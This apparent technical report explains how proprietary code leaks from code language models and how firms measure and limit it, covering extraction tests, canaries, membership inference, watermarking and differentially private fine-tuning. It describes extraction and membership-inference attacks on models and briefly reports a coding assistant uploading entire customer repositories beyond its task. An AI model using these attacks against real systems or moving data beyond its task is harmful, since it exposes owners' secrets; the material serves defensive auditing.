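# Watermarking and Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning as Defences Against Leakage of Proprietary Code from Language Models

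## How private code leaks from a language model

Language models learn to write code from existing code, some of which is private. A model may later reproduce passages of its training data, or respond in ways that let an observer work out which files it was trained on. Both matter to organisations that train models on their own source code, because repositories often contain things their owners would never publish, such as pricing rules or passwords that somebody forgot to delete. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of defence. Differential privacy changes the training so that no single piece of code can affect the model much. Watermarking hides a pattern in code, a dataset or a model that the owner can look for later.

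JetBrains, which makes programming tools, is one such firm. Its researchers further trained Mellum, the company's code-completion model, on 8 million examples from JetBrains' internal repositories in the programming language Kotlin. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a research model that the company has not deployed.

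A project at IBM shows why a firm would train a model on its private code. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) worked with two private repositories, the larger of which holds 13 million lines of C and C++. They asked several models to fill in the arguments of an in-house logging call. GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model from OpenAI, got three of the required arguments and one optional one, and took 30 seconds or more. A model less than a tenth of that size, which IBM had trained on the private code, gave usable values for every required argument in about a second. The larger model's training data did not include the in-house conventions.

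Private code can also leak without any such training. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceXAI, was sending customers' entire repositories to company-controlled cloud storage. In one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI promised to delete everything, but developers may still have to replace any passwords or access keys stored in those repositories. The leak did not depend on a model memorising code, so a customer that had trained its own models with every precaution would have been just as exposed.

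### What a code model stores

Here is an invented function of the kind a firm might want to keep to itself:

```python
def late_fee(balance, tier):
    if tier == "partner":
        return balance * 0.0137
```

A language model handles this text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as `def`, `return` or a bracket. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token; otherwise it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities.

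Any competent code model puts almost all its probability on a colon after `tier == "partner"`, but thousands of numbers are plausible after `balance *`. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the candidate tokens have probabilities *p*, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them, in bits. One token at 0.99 and another at 0.01 give about 0.08 bits, while a thousand equally likely tokens give about 10 bits. The secret in `late_fee` is the rate, and a model that was not trained on this function has high entropy at the position where the rate appears.

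Training changes these probabilities. Pre-training is the long initial run over a vast corpus (for Mellum, more than 4 trillion tokens of public code). It adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each time `late_fee` appears in the fine-tuning data, the update raises the probability of `0.0137` at that point in the function. After enough repetitions, the model may put nearly all its probability on that number, so that anyone who types the first two lines of the function gets the third.

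Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training data, exactly or nearly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines it as the model giving a particular training sequence a very high probability. This requires a high probability at almost every token, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model draws its tokens at random and the passage is 50 tokens long, a common length in tests. If the right token has probability 0.99 at every step, the model produces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per step, the figure drops to about 0.5%. A long verbatim copy is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised that particular text, unless the text is so conventional that any model would write it.

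Current models memorise some specific lines of code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined a public benchmark made from real bug fixes in open-source projects. Given part of one bug's description, GPT-5.2 produced the fix, including the exact new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another project word for word. But these projects are public and much discussed, and the same lines probably occur many times in the training data, so these results don't show that a model would memorise a function that appears in only one file of one firm's repository.

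Experiments on fine-tuning are closer to the firm's situation. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, fine-tuned the open model StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files that were not in its pre-training data, then recovered some of that code by prompting the model with the text that preceded it. They point out that fine-tuning sets are often small, curated and proprietary, so leaks from them are likely to be more valuable than leaks from a scrape of the web. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, found that fine-tuned models mostly memorise snippets that are frequent and have low entropy. A fee rate that appears once is therefore probably at somewhat less risk than a helper function that developers have pasted into forty files. Smaller models leaked more of their fine-tuning data in the first study, but memorisation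 increased with model size in the second.

Many of these projects use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. A square block of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so training changes only 65,536 numbers. Models fine-tuned this way can still memorise private code. Catal and colleagues used even thinner matrices, and their ordinary fine-tuned models memorised snippets.

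A model can leak what a function does without copying its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3-32B, an open model, the opening of a function from its training data. The model wrote a version that shared little text with the original but behaved the same on 80% of the test inputs. The version from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model trained on that data, matched the original on none of them. This kind of memorisation may matter more to a firm protecting a trading algorithm, and a search for matching text will usually miss it.

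### Four routes out

The simplest way for private code to leak is for a firm's own fine-tuned model to repeat it to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Inside a company, the repository system controls who can read each project, but a model fine-tuned on all the projects has no such restrictions. A contractor with access to the completion tool can therefore receive code from a project they have no permission to open. If the firm sells the model or builds it into a product, customers can receive private code in the same way. Passwords and access keys left in the code are a particular danger because someone can use them after a single successful completion.

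An assistant can also reveal private code that its model never memorised. In 2025 the security company Lasso found that people could still use Microsoft Copilot to reach the contents of more than 20,000 repositories that had since been made private. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed the repositories when they were public. Copilot retrieved the code from that index, so changing how the model was trained would not have prevented the leak. The same applies to any assistant that looks up documents while it answers.

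An outsider who already has a snippet of code may instead learn only that it was in the training set, which is called membership inference. Grigorenko and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the fine-tuned model, see the probability it assigns to a piece of code, and run the public model from which the firm started. If the fine-tuned model assigns a snippet a much higher probability than the public model does, the snippet was probably in the private data. A competitor can learn this way that the firm uses a certain algorithm, or an intruder can learn that its code base contains a function with a known security hole. Membership inference reveals less than a recited function does, but researchers treat it as the basic attack from which others are built, and it is often easier to measure.

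Code can also leak when another company trains its own model on it without permission. The company may have obtained the code by theft, through a leak or from a service that handled it. The owner cannot see the training data or the weights and can only query the finished model. In this case the owner wants membership inference, usually treated as a privacy attack, to succeed, because it could show that the model was trained on the code.

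It can be hard to tell whether a company has permission to train on someone's code. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has trained its models on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out, but not on data from business and enterprise customers. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning as stored. But code from a private repository that a developer has open while using Copilot counts as interaction data and can be used for training. A small firm whose programmers use personal plans may therefore have agreed to training on its private code without anyone deciding to. The courts have also left the larger question of training open. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking code from public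 GitHub repositories. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given adequate notice of a claim about what goes into AI systems.

Finally, code can leak when staff paste it into an outside service. In 2023 a Samsung employee reportedly uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, and the company temporarily banned such tools (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). The Grok Build uploads were similar, except that the tool uploaded the code itself. Neither differential privacy nor watermarking addresses this route, because the code has left the firm before any training begins. The remedies are contracts, network controls, and models that run on the firm's own machines. If the service later trains on the code, the firm also faces the unauthorised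 training described above.

### What the defences are for

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record during training. If the same model is trained twice, once with the file that contains `late_fee` and once without it, differentially private training guarantees that any given outcome is almost equally likely in both cases. Two numbers chosen in advance, epsilon and delta, set how much the likelihoods can differ. The training procedure caps how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise. The noise is meant to hide a rate found in only one file, while the model still learns a logging convention found in thousands of files because thousands of examples push the weights the same way. Differential privacy can only help if whoever trains the model chooses to use it.

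A watermark leaves a mark that someone can find after a leak, but it does not prevent or reduce the leak. What finding the mark proves depends on where it was.

An output watermark is a pattern in the code that a model generates. The operator adds it by biasing the model's choice of tokens according to a secret key, or by altering the code after generation, and later checks suspicious files for it. A positive result means that the model probably wrote the file, but does not show whether it copied the contents from private training data.

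A dataset watermark is a subtle pattern, such as a rule about how certain variable names go together, that the owner of a repository adds to the code before anyone else obtains it. A model trained on the marked code learns the pattern, and the owner detects it by querying the model. *PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that this gives evidence after an infringement but does not prevent one.

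A model watermark is an odd, prearranged response that the owner trains a model to give to a secret prompt. The owner then tries that prompt on any model that looks like a copy. This helps protect against theft of model files, such as that of Miqu, which leaked onto the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. Such theft matters for private code because anyone who has the file can keep extracting code from it without interference.

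An owner uses a dataset watermark to check whether someone else trained a model on their data, and a model watermark to check whether someone took a model the owner trained. The two are easy to mix up because in both cases the owner sends prompts to a suspect model and looks for a telltale answer.

The literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, note that the same trigger-and-response technique is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They reserve "fingerprint" for traits a model already has and "watermark" for marks that someone adds on purpose. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead classifies model watermarking as a kind of fingerprinting. It is therefore worth asking a vendor who offers "watermarking" what carries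 the mark.

| Route | Differentially private fine-tuning | Output watermark | Dataset watermark | Model watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's model repeats private code | Limit what the model absorbs from any one record | Let the firm recognise code its model generated | None | Identify a stolen copy of the model |
| An outsider learns that certain code was in the training set | Make the model behave almost the same with or without that code | None | None | None |
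| Another company trains on the code without permission | None; the other company controls the training | None | Give the owner evidence that the training happened | None |
| Staff paste code into an outside service | None | None | None | None |

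## Measuring the leak before choosing a defence

A firm can measure how much its fine-tuned model leaks by attacking it. The firm decides what must not leak, plants canaries, builds an extraction test, runs membership inference, and compares the results with those from the base model, the public model before fine-tuning. Repeating the tests after adopting a defence shows how much the defence reduced leakage. Before training begins, the firm has to add the canaries to the training data and hold back some private code as a control.

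### Choosing what must not leak

Much of a repository is of no use to a thief. Of the 3,000 training snippets that Catal and colleagues tested, 23.6% were documentation and 18.4% were data structures such as JSON, and nearly a fifth of the actual code was import statements. A single leak rate for that mixture is a poor guide to whether a firm's pricing rules leak. Meeus and colleagues instead took functions of 10 to 50 lines and had a language model select those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. A firm can do the same, although its own developers probably know better than a model which functions matter.

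The choice of what to protect also affects which test to run. A single leak of a password can do the damage, and canaries are a good stand-in for passwords. A trading algorithm can leak in rewritten form, so testers need to run the code the model generates as well as read it. If the firm mainly wants to hide that it uses a certain algorithm, membership inference is the relevant attack.

### Building an extraction test

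An extraction test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Catal and colleagues collected 25 Python repositories created after the release of the newest model in the study, so that little of the code could have been in any model's pre-training data. They fine-tuned six models on 80% of the code, drew 3,000 random 100-token snippets from that 80%, and used the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt. Each model generated five completions per prompt, using the kind of random sampling a deployed assistant uses. A snippet counted as memorised if any of the five matched the snippet's remaining 50 tokens.

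They counted both exact and near matches. A near match was one that scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages four comparisons: shared runs of tokens, shared runs with extra weight on keywords, similarity of syntax tree (the nested structure of the code), and similarity of data flow (which values feed into which variables). Finally, they discarded every snippet that the base model had already memorised, because new repositories contain plenty of old text, and a fine-tuned model that reproduces a standard licence hasn't leaked anything private.

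Licences still leaked most often, by a wide margin, but they made up only 0.7% of the benchmark, so the result rests on about 21 snippets. Among the kinds of code, import statements leaked most often. The researchers express the greater risk to frequent and simple snippets as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio above 1 means that the odds rise with the factor. For frequency, the ratio was 3.17 across the broad types of snippet and 8.91 across the kinds of code. For complexity, which they estimated from how well the text compresses, the ratios were 0.60 and 0.38 respectively, so complex snippets were at less risk. The paper gives no unit for either factor, so a firm can tell from these ratios whether a factor raises or lowers the risk, but can't use them to calculate a risk estimate.

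Control flow, meaning if-statements and loops, ranked second among the kinds of code, and most of the copies were near copies. This is the worrying result for a firm with valuable business rules, because programmers usually write such rules as control flow. The paper gives a figure of 25.2% for this finding, but that is also control flow's share of the code snippets in the benchmark, so it may not be a memorisation rate.

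### Catching copied logic

Suppose a model trained on the `late_fee` function completes it like this:

```python
RATES = {"partner": 0.0137}

def late_fee(balance, tier):
    if tier in RATES:
        return balance * RATES[tier]
```

This version charges every customer the same fee as the original and contains the secret rate, but an exact-match test would record no leak. Near matching catches more leaks, but not all of them. If the model had only renamed the variables, the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU would stay close to 1, and the two token-based parts would need to average about 0.7 for the total to pass 0.85. Thoroughly renamed code can score below that, and a restructured function like the one above is even less likely to pass.

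Meeus and colleagues instead run the code. An AI coding agent sets up an environment in which the original function works, invents about ten inputs, runs the original and the model's version, and compares everything observable, including return values, errors and files written. They count a function as copied if the two versions agree on at least 80% of the inputs, the text is dissimilar, and an earlier checkpoint of the model fails the same comparison. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. For OLMo-3-32B, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged. Text comparison also produced false alarms, as 66.9% of the functions it flagged did not behave like the original, often because the overlap was in boilerplate or comments.

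Some of the apparent copying may come from general programming skill, which had improved by the later checkpoint. Running the code is also slow, at two to five minutes per function. A faster alternative is to ask a strong language model whether two functions are equivalent. The best such judge found 68% of the copies and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions.

### Extraction from StarCoder2

Salerno and colleagues measured how much more code a model reproduces from its fine-tuning data after fine-tuning than before. They fine-tuned StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters for three epochs, or full passes, on their 20,000 Java files. These came from repositories under strong copyleft licences, which StarCoder2's makers had excluded from pre-training. The researchers then gave each model 100 tokens from a training file, generated the next 50 with greedy decoding, and counted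 only exact matches. The table shows the share of passages each model completed after fine-tuning, with the base model's share in brackets.

| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% (2.4%) | 6.1% (1.9%) | 7.5% (2.3%) |
| 2 | 23.7% (6.5%) | 23.8% (5.7%) | 35.2% (7.5%) |
| 3 | 45.1% (12.2%) | 45.0% (10.2%) | 54.4% (12.7%) |
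| More than 3 | 63.1% (26.3%) | 57.8% (24.9%) | 60.9% (30.0%) |

Going from one copy of a passage to two multiplies the leak by about four or five, so removing duplicates before training looks like an easy first step whatever defence follows. Smaller models leaked more only in the bottom row, though the researchers give this as a reason for firms to prefer larger ones. For passages with one, two or three copies, fine-tuning increased the leak most in the largest model and least in the smallest, which agrees with the result of Catal and colleagues. I would not choose a model's size on privacy grounds from this evidence.

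 A firm that has already removed its duplicates should expect a larger model to leak more.

The researchers also classified 917 passages that each appeared three times in the training data. The fine-tuned 15-billion-parameter model recited 195 of 284 licences and 64 of 117 "data carriers", such as dictionaries, where a firm might keep a table of prices. It recited 88 of 223 passages of code logic, while the 3-billion-parameter model recited 56. Names, email addresses and GitHub links also leaked.

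Fine-tuning, however, reduced leakage of pre-training data. When prompted with 250 tokens from each passage, the 15-billion-parameter base model completed 54.9% of the passages, and the fine-tuned version completed 23.5%.

### Planting canaries

A canary is an invented string that a firm plants in its training data to see whether the model later reveals it. The string appears nowhere else, so the model can't have learned it from public code, and the firm can include it in a test report without exposing a real password.

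Testers can detect that a model has memorised a canary before the model outputs it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes and then ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the trained model gave them. If the true code has rank *r*, its exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ *r*. Rank 1 gives the maximum, about 13.3, and rank 5,000 gives 1, the median for random guessing.

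Their main finding was that the result depends heavily on how the tester plants the canary. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries, with a code in each canary's answer. When the query also contained the code, the model learned to copy it into the answer, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the query omitted the code, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. They did not test code completion, but the same effect seems likely there. If an access key appears at the top of a file and again further down, a model can learn to copy the second from the first without storing either. Canaries should therefore look like the real secrets, which often appear once, with no nearby text that reveals them.

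Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training and which other canaries are in the run. In Qwen3-1.7B, canaries that appeared eight times in the last fifth of training had a median exposure of 6.80, compared with 3.26 for those in the first fifth. In GPT-OSS-20B, trained with a decaying learning rate, the early canaries were more exposed. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the run also included canaries with other repetition counts. Low exposure under one training setup is therefore weak evidence of low exposure under another.

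*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, by Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google Research (2026), describes how to write canaries. The tester prompts the base model for text in the format of the private data, with the randomness turned up so that the results are odd but plausible. The team made 6,000 canaries, planted half in a set of company emails and held back the rest. After fine-tuning, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary, asked for the next 10, and subtracted the number of successes on the held-back half from the number on the planted half. They recommend planting canaries in the final training run, so that the audit covers the model the firm will deploy. Ten copies of each canary replaced 6.4% of their training data, and they suggest that a production run might use fewer.

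### Running membership inference

Membership inference works on real passages as well as planted ones. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which a detector uses the model's token probabilities to label code with low perplexity as training data. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty, roughly as the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between.

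The method described in *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* uses only the model under test. It can therefore wrongly flag boilerplate as training data, because any competent model predicts a standard import block.

Mitchell and colleagues correct for this by scoring each passage as its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the base model. If the base model gives `0.0137`, the rate in `late_fee`, a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the fine-tuned model gives it 1 in 2, that token adds about 9 bits to the score. The colon after the condition adds almost nothing, because both models give it a probability near 1. The tester then picks a threshold and classifies every passage that scores above it as training data.

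Researchers often summarise such an attack by its AUC, the probability that a random training passage scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Grigorenko and colleagues attacked JetBrains' model, fine-tuned without differential privacy, and reached an AUC of 0.901.

A low AUC can hide a dangerous attack. An attack that identifies 5% of the training passages with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. But in a training set of 8 million examples, like JetBrains', it would identify 400,000 with certainty. The more useful measure is the true positive rate (the share of training passages that the attack catches) at a very low false positive rate (the share of unseen passages that it wrongly flags). For this attack, the true positive rate is 5% at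 zero false positives.

The false positive rate has to be low because most snippets that an attacker tries will not be in the training set. Say a rival tests 10,000 snippets, of which 100 are members, with an attack that catches half of the members. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attack returns 50 correct hits and 990 false ones. At 0.1%, the false hits fall to about 10, and the rival can act on the list. A measure with a high AUC can still miss many copies at a low false positive rate. All the similarity measures that Meeus and colleagues compared on real data had an AUC above 0.80, but at a false positive rate of 1% the text-based ones caught 26% to 29% of copied functions and the best language-model judge caught 68%.

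### Comparing with the base model and with unseen code

The bracketed figures for StarCoder2 show why every test should include the base model. Before any fine-tuning, the models completed a quarter or more of the most duplicated passages. The smallest model completed 120 of the 917 passages, and 107 of those were licence text.

The base model alone is not a sufficient control, because fine-tuning also teaches house style. A model that has learned a firm's logging convention may correctly complete a logging call in a file it never trained on. The private code the firm held back from training controls for this. Catal and colleagues held back 20% of their data but used it to measure perplexity, not extraction, so some of the import statements they counted as memorised may be learned convention.

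*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formal test. The tester scores the suspect passage and *N* comparable passages that the model never saw, then counts the number *k* of unseen passages that score at least as high. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*N* + 1). If the tester claims memorisation only when the p-value is at most 1%, a suspect passage that the model never saw has at most a 1% chance of being wrongly called memorised. A 1% limit requires at least 99 unseen passages, and a stricter limit requires more.

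Tests on short passages can overstate leakage, because a model can sometimes complete text it never saw in training. On Wikipedia text, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token endings from its training data and 1.84% from articles written after its training cutoff, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. With 50-token endings, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

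### Why a failed extraction proves little

A successful extraction, checked against controls, is good evidence that the model memorised the passage. A failed extraction shows only that one prompt and one way of generating text did not reproduce it, so the measured rate is a lower bound on memorisation.

In the StarCoder2 tests, extraction depended heavily on prompt length. When Salerno and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 100 to 250 tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model's extraction rate on the most duplicated passages rose from 61% to 89%. Part of that rise came from the passages becoming easier to guess, since the base model's rate also rose, from 30% to 41%, but the gap between the two models widened from 31 to 47 points.

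The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a secret each time, five samples will reveal it about 5% of the time, and a thousand will almost certainly reveal it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by their controlled comparison, but that only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The smaller figure is the practical risk for a firm worried about users of its completion tool. The larger one is more relevant if someone may steal the weights, because a thief can read the probabilities directly and has no limit on attempts.

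Testing a sample can also miss leaks in the rest of the training set. If a test extracts none of 3,000 random snippets, the true extraction rate for that test could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence), or 8,000 snippets in a training set of 8 million.

### Newer models and whole repositories

All these tests assume that the tester knows what was in the training data. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to detect memorization without this knowledge in eight open code models, including DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. They altered each prompt in small steps and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next, on the theory that a model reciting memorized code fails abruptly, while one that understands the problem gets worse gradually. StarCoder scored up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training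 data, while Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. For an audit, the method is suggestive at best. As the researchers acknowledge, a large drop can also mean that the model never understood the problem, and a model that fails from the start has no performance to lose.

Snippet tests also miss current coding agents' ability to write whole projects. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, gave agents a written specification and an empty workspace with no internet access, and asked them to rebuild 186 public GitHub projects with a median length of about 7,400 lines. Hidden tests checked whether each result worked. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed every test on 67.7% of the projects in a single attempt. A pass shows that the program works, but not whether the agent wrote the code from the specification or recalled it from training.

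A firm can adapt this set-up to look for leaks in its own code. It would write a specification for one sensitive project, have the fine-tuned model and the base model each build it without internet access, and compare both results with the original. If the fine-tuned model's version shares far more text or logic with the original than the base model's does, the fine-tuned model has probably memorised part of the project. House style will explain some of the difference, so the firm should run the same comparison on a project it held back from training. An extraction test that prompts the model with the first half of a snippet does not test for this kind of leak, in which the prompt contains none of the original code.

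## Fine-tuning with differential privacy, step by step

An extraction test finds only the leaks that its prompts trigger. Differential privacy (DP) sets a limit in advance on what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This limit is proven for the training procedure, so it holds only if the firm follows that procedure exactly, and it covers only whatever the firm counts as one record.

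### What epsilon and delta promise

Let *M* be the training procedure. It uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different models. Two datasets *D* and *D′* are neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

In the `late_fee` example, let *S* be the outcome that the trained model, given the first two lines, writes `0.0137`. Suppose a model trained without the file would do this once in 1,000 runs. With ε = 1, training on the file can raise that to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. With ε = 4, the limit is about 55 in 1,000, plus δ. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts how often the model writes the rate.

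The guarantee compares training with and without that one record. If three other files contain the same rate, the model may reproduce it whether or not it trained on this file, and DP permits that.

Delta allows for rare outcomes in which the e^ε limit fails. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that practitioners usually set it well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of individuals in the data. At δ = 1/*n*, a procedure could publish each record in full with probability 1/*n* and still satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0. It would expose one record on average. Catal and colleagues set delta to exactly 1/*n*. Their training method doesn't publish records like this, but the guarantee they state is too loose to rule it out.

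A DP guarantee survives any computation that doesn't use the private data again, so a firm can compress the model or answer unlimited queries with it. Even someone who steals the weights and prompts the model without limit learns no more about a record than ε and δ allow. But privacy loss adds up when a firm trains repeatedly on the same data. If it fine-tunes a new model on the same repositories every month at ε = 1, simple addition gives ε = 12 after a year against someone who sees all twelve models.

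### One step of DP-SGD

Most DP fine-tuning uses DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. A gradient is a list with one number for each trainable weight, showing how to change that weight to make a training example more probable. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. A surprising example, such as a fee rate the model has never met, has a large gradient and can dominate the average. DP-SGD prevents this in five moves, which it repeats at every step:

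1. Draw a random batch. Each of the *N* records enters independently with probability *q* = *B*/*N*, where *B* is the intended batch size. This is Poisson sampling, and the actual size of the batch varies from step to step.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only the total, so this takes extra computation.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit *C*, scale it down until its length is *C*.
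4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every entry, and divide by *B*. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Update the weights with the noisy average.

Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned JetBrains' Mellum on 80,000 examples with *C* = 0.5, σ = 0.2746 and *B* = 512. Clipping would shrink a gradient of length 2 to a quarter of its size and leave one of length 0.3 unchanged. The noise on each entry of the sum had a standard deviation of about 0.14, and *q* was 0.64%.

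After clipping, including `late_fee` in a batch can shift the sum by at most *C*, and the noise obscures shifts of that size. Most batches don't include the function, and an attacker doesn't know which ones do. This uncertainty adds a good deal of privacy, an effect called amplification by subsampling.

A program called a privacy accountant tracks the cumulative privacy loss over all the steps. It can compute epsilon from σ, or the σ the firm needs to meet a target epsilon. The loss at each step is random and partly cancels out over the run, so a modern accountant reports a much smaller total than the sum of the worst-case losses. In the JetBrains run, epsilon rose as the model saw more data, and the researchers stopped at ε ≈ 30, after 1% of the 8 million examples that the ordinary model trained on.

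### How the settings interact

The noise is proportional to the clipping norm *C*, so changing *C* alone does not change epsilon. Catal and colleagues write that a smaller *C* gives stronger privacy, but that would be true only if the noise did not shrink with it. *C* does affect learning. If it is too high, the noise swamps typical gradients, and if it is too low, clipping shrinks the gradients of the unusual examples from which the model had most to learn. Catal and colleagues chose 1.5, which they report affected about a fifth of the gradients.

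Privacy loss increases with the number of training steps. When the noise is large, epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps roughly doubles it. A firm that wants to train for more steps at the same epsilon must raise σ.

A larger batch leaves less noise in the average, because the program divides the noise by *B*. But it also raises *q*, which weakens the amplification, so the accountant gives a larger σ. While batches are small, σ needs to grow more slowly than *B*, so enlarging the batch helps. Eventually σ must grow in proportion to *B*, and the benefit levels off. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), larger batches generally gave better models at ε = 1. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026),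 the usefulness of DP-SGD for language models depends on very large batches. By that standard, the batch of 32 that Catal and colleagues used is small.

LoRA helps because training adds noise to the gradient of every trainable parameter, and LoRA has fewer of them. With *d* trainable parameters, the noise vector has a length of about σ*C*√*d*, while a single record still contributes at most *C*. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, √*d* is 4,096. Training rank-8 LoRA matrices instead reduces *d* to 65,536 and √*d* to 256, so the noise vector is 16 times shorter, although the noise per parameter has the same scale.

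Doubling the rank makes the noise vector about 1.4 times longer but lets the model learn more complicated changes. Grigorenko and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 64 and settled on 8. LoRA also multiplies its small matrices by a fixed scale, set by a parameter called alpha. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* raised alpha from 32 to 512 for private training instead of raising the learning rate. A larger alpha amplifies what the matrices have learned without adding noise to the gradients, but it also amplifies any noise they have absorbed.

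### From epsilon to a limit on the attacker

The definition turns directly into a limit on membership inference. Let *S* be the set of outcomes on which the attacker declares that a snippet was in the training data. If the snippet was there, the probability of *S* is the attack's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability of *S* is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

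The table applies this formula with a negligible delta. The last column covers a simpler game, in which a coin flip decides whether the snippet goes into the training data and the attacker guesses the result. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) derives a cap on the attacker's accuracy, which is 1/(1 + e^−ε) if the attacker has no other information.

| ε | Most members caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.001% | Best accuracy on a coin flip |
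|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.0074% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.055% | 98.2% |
| 10 | no cap | no cap | 22% | 99.995% |
| 30 | no cap | no cap | no cap | over 99.999% |

The rival who tests 10,000 snippets, of which 100 were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1% gets about 10 false hits. The rival can expect at most 5 or 6 correct hits at ε = 4, and fewer than one at ε = 1. An attack that makes no false hits can identify at most a fraction δ of the training snippets.

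At ε = 10 the theorem still constrains a very cautious attacker, who accepts only one false positive in 100,000. At ε = 30 it constrains no attacker of practical interest. Grigorenko and colleagues instead defend their setting on the grounds that the attack they ran did much worse against the private model. A better attack could overturn that evidence, whereas the theorem's guarantee at ε = 1 holds for any attack.

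### What counts as one record

A firm can halve its reported epsilon by cutting its files into smaller pieces and counting each piece as a record. The secrets are the same, but each record now holds less of them. The unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record, therefore matters more than any other setting, and an epsilon is meaningless without it.

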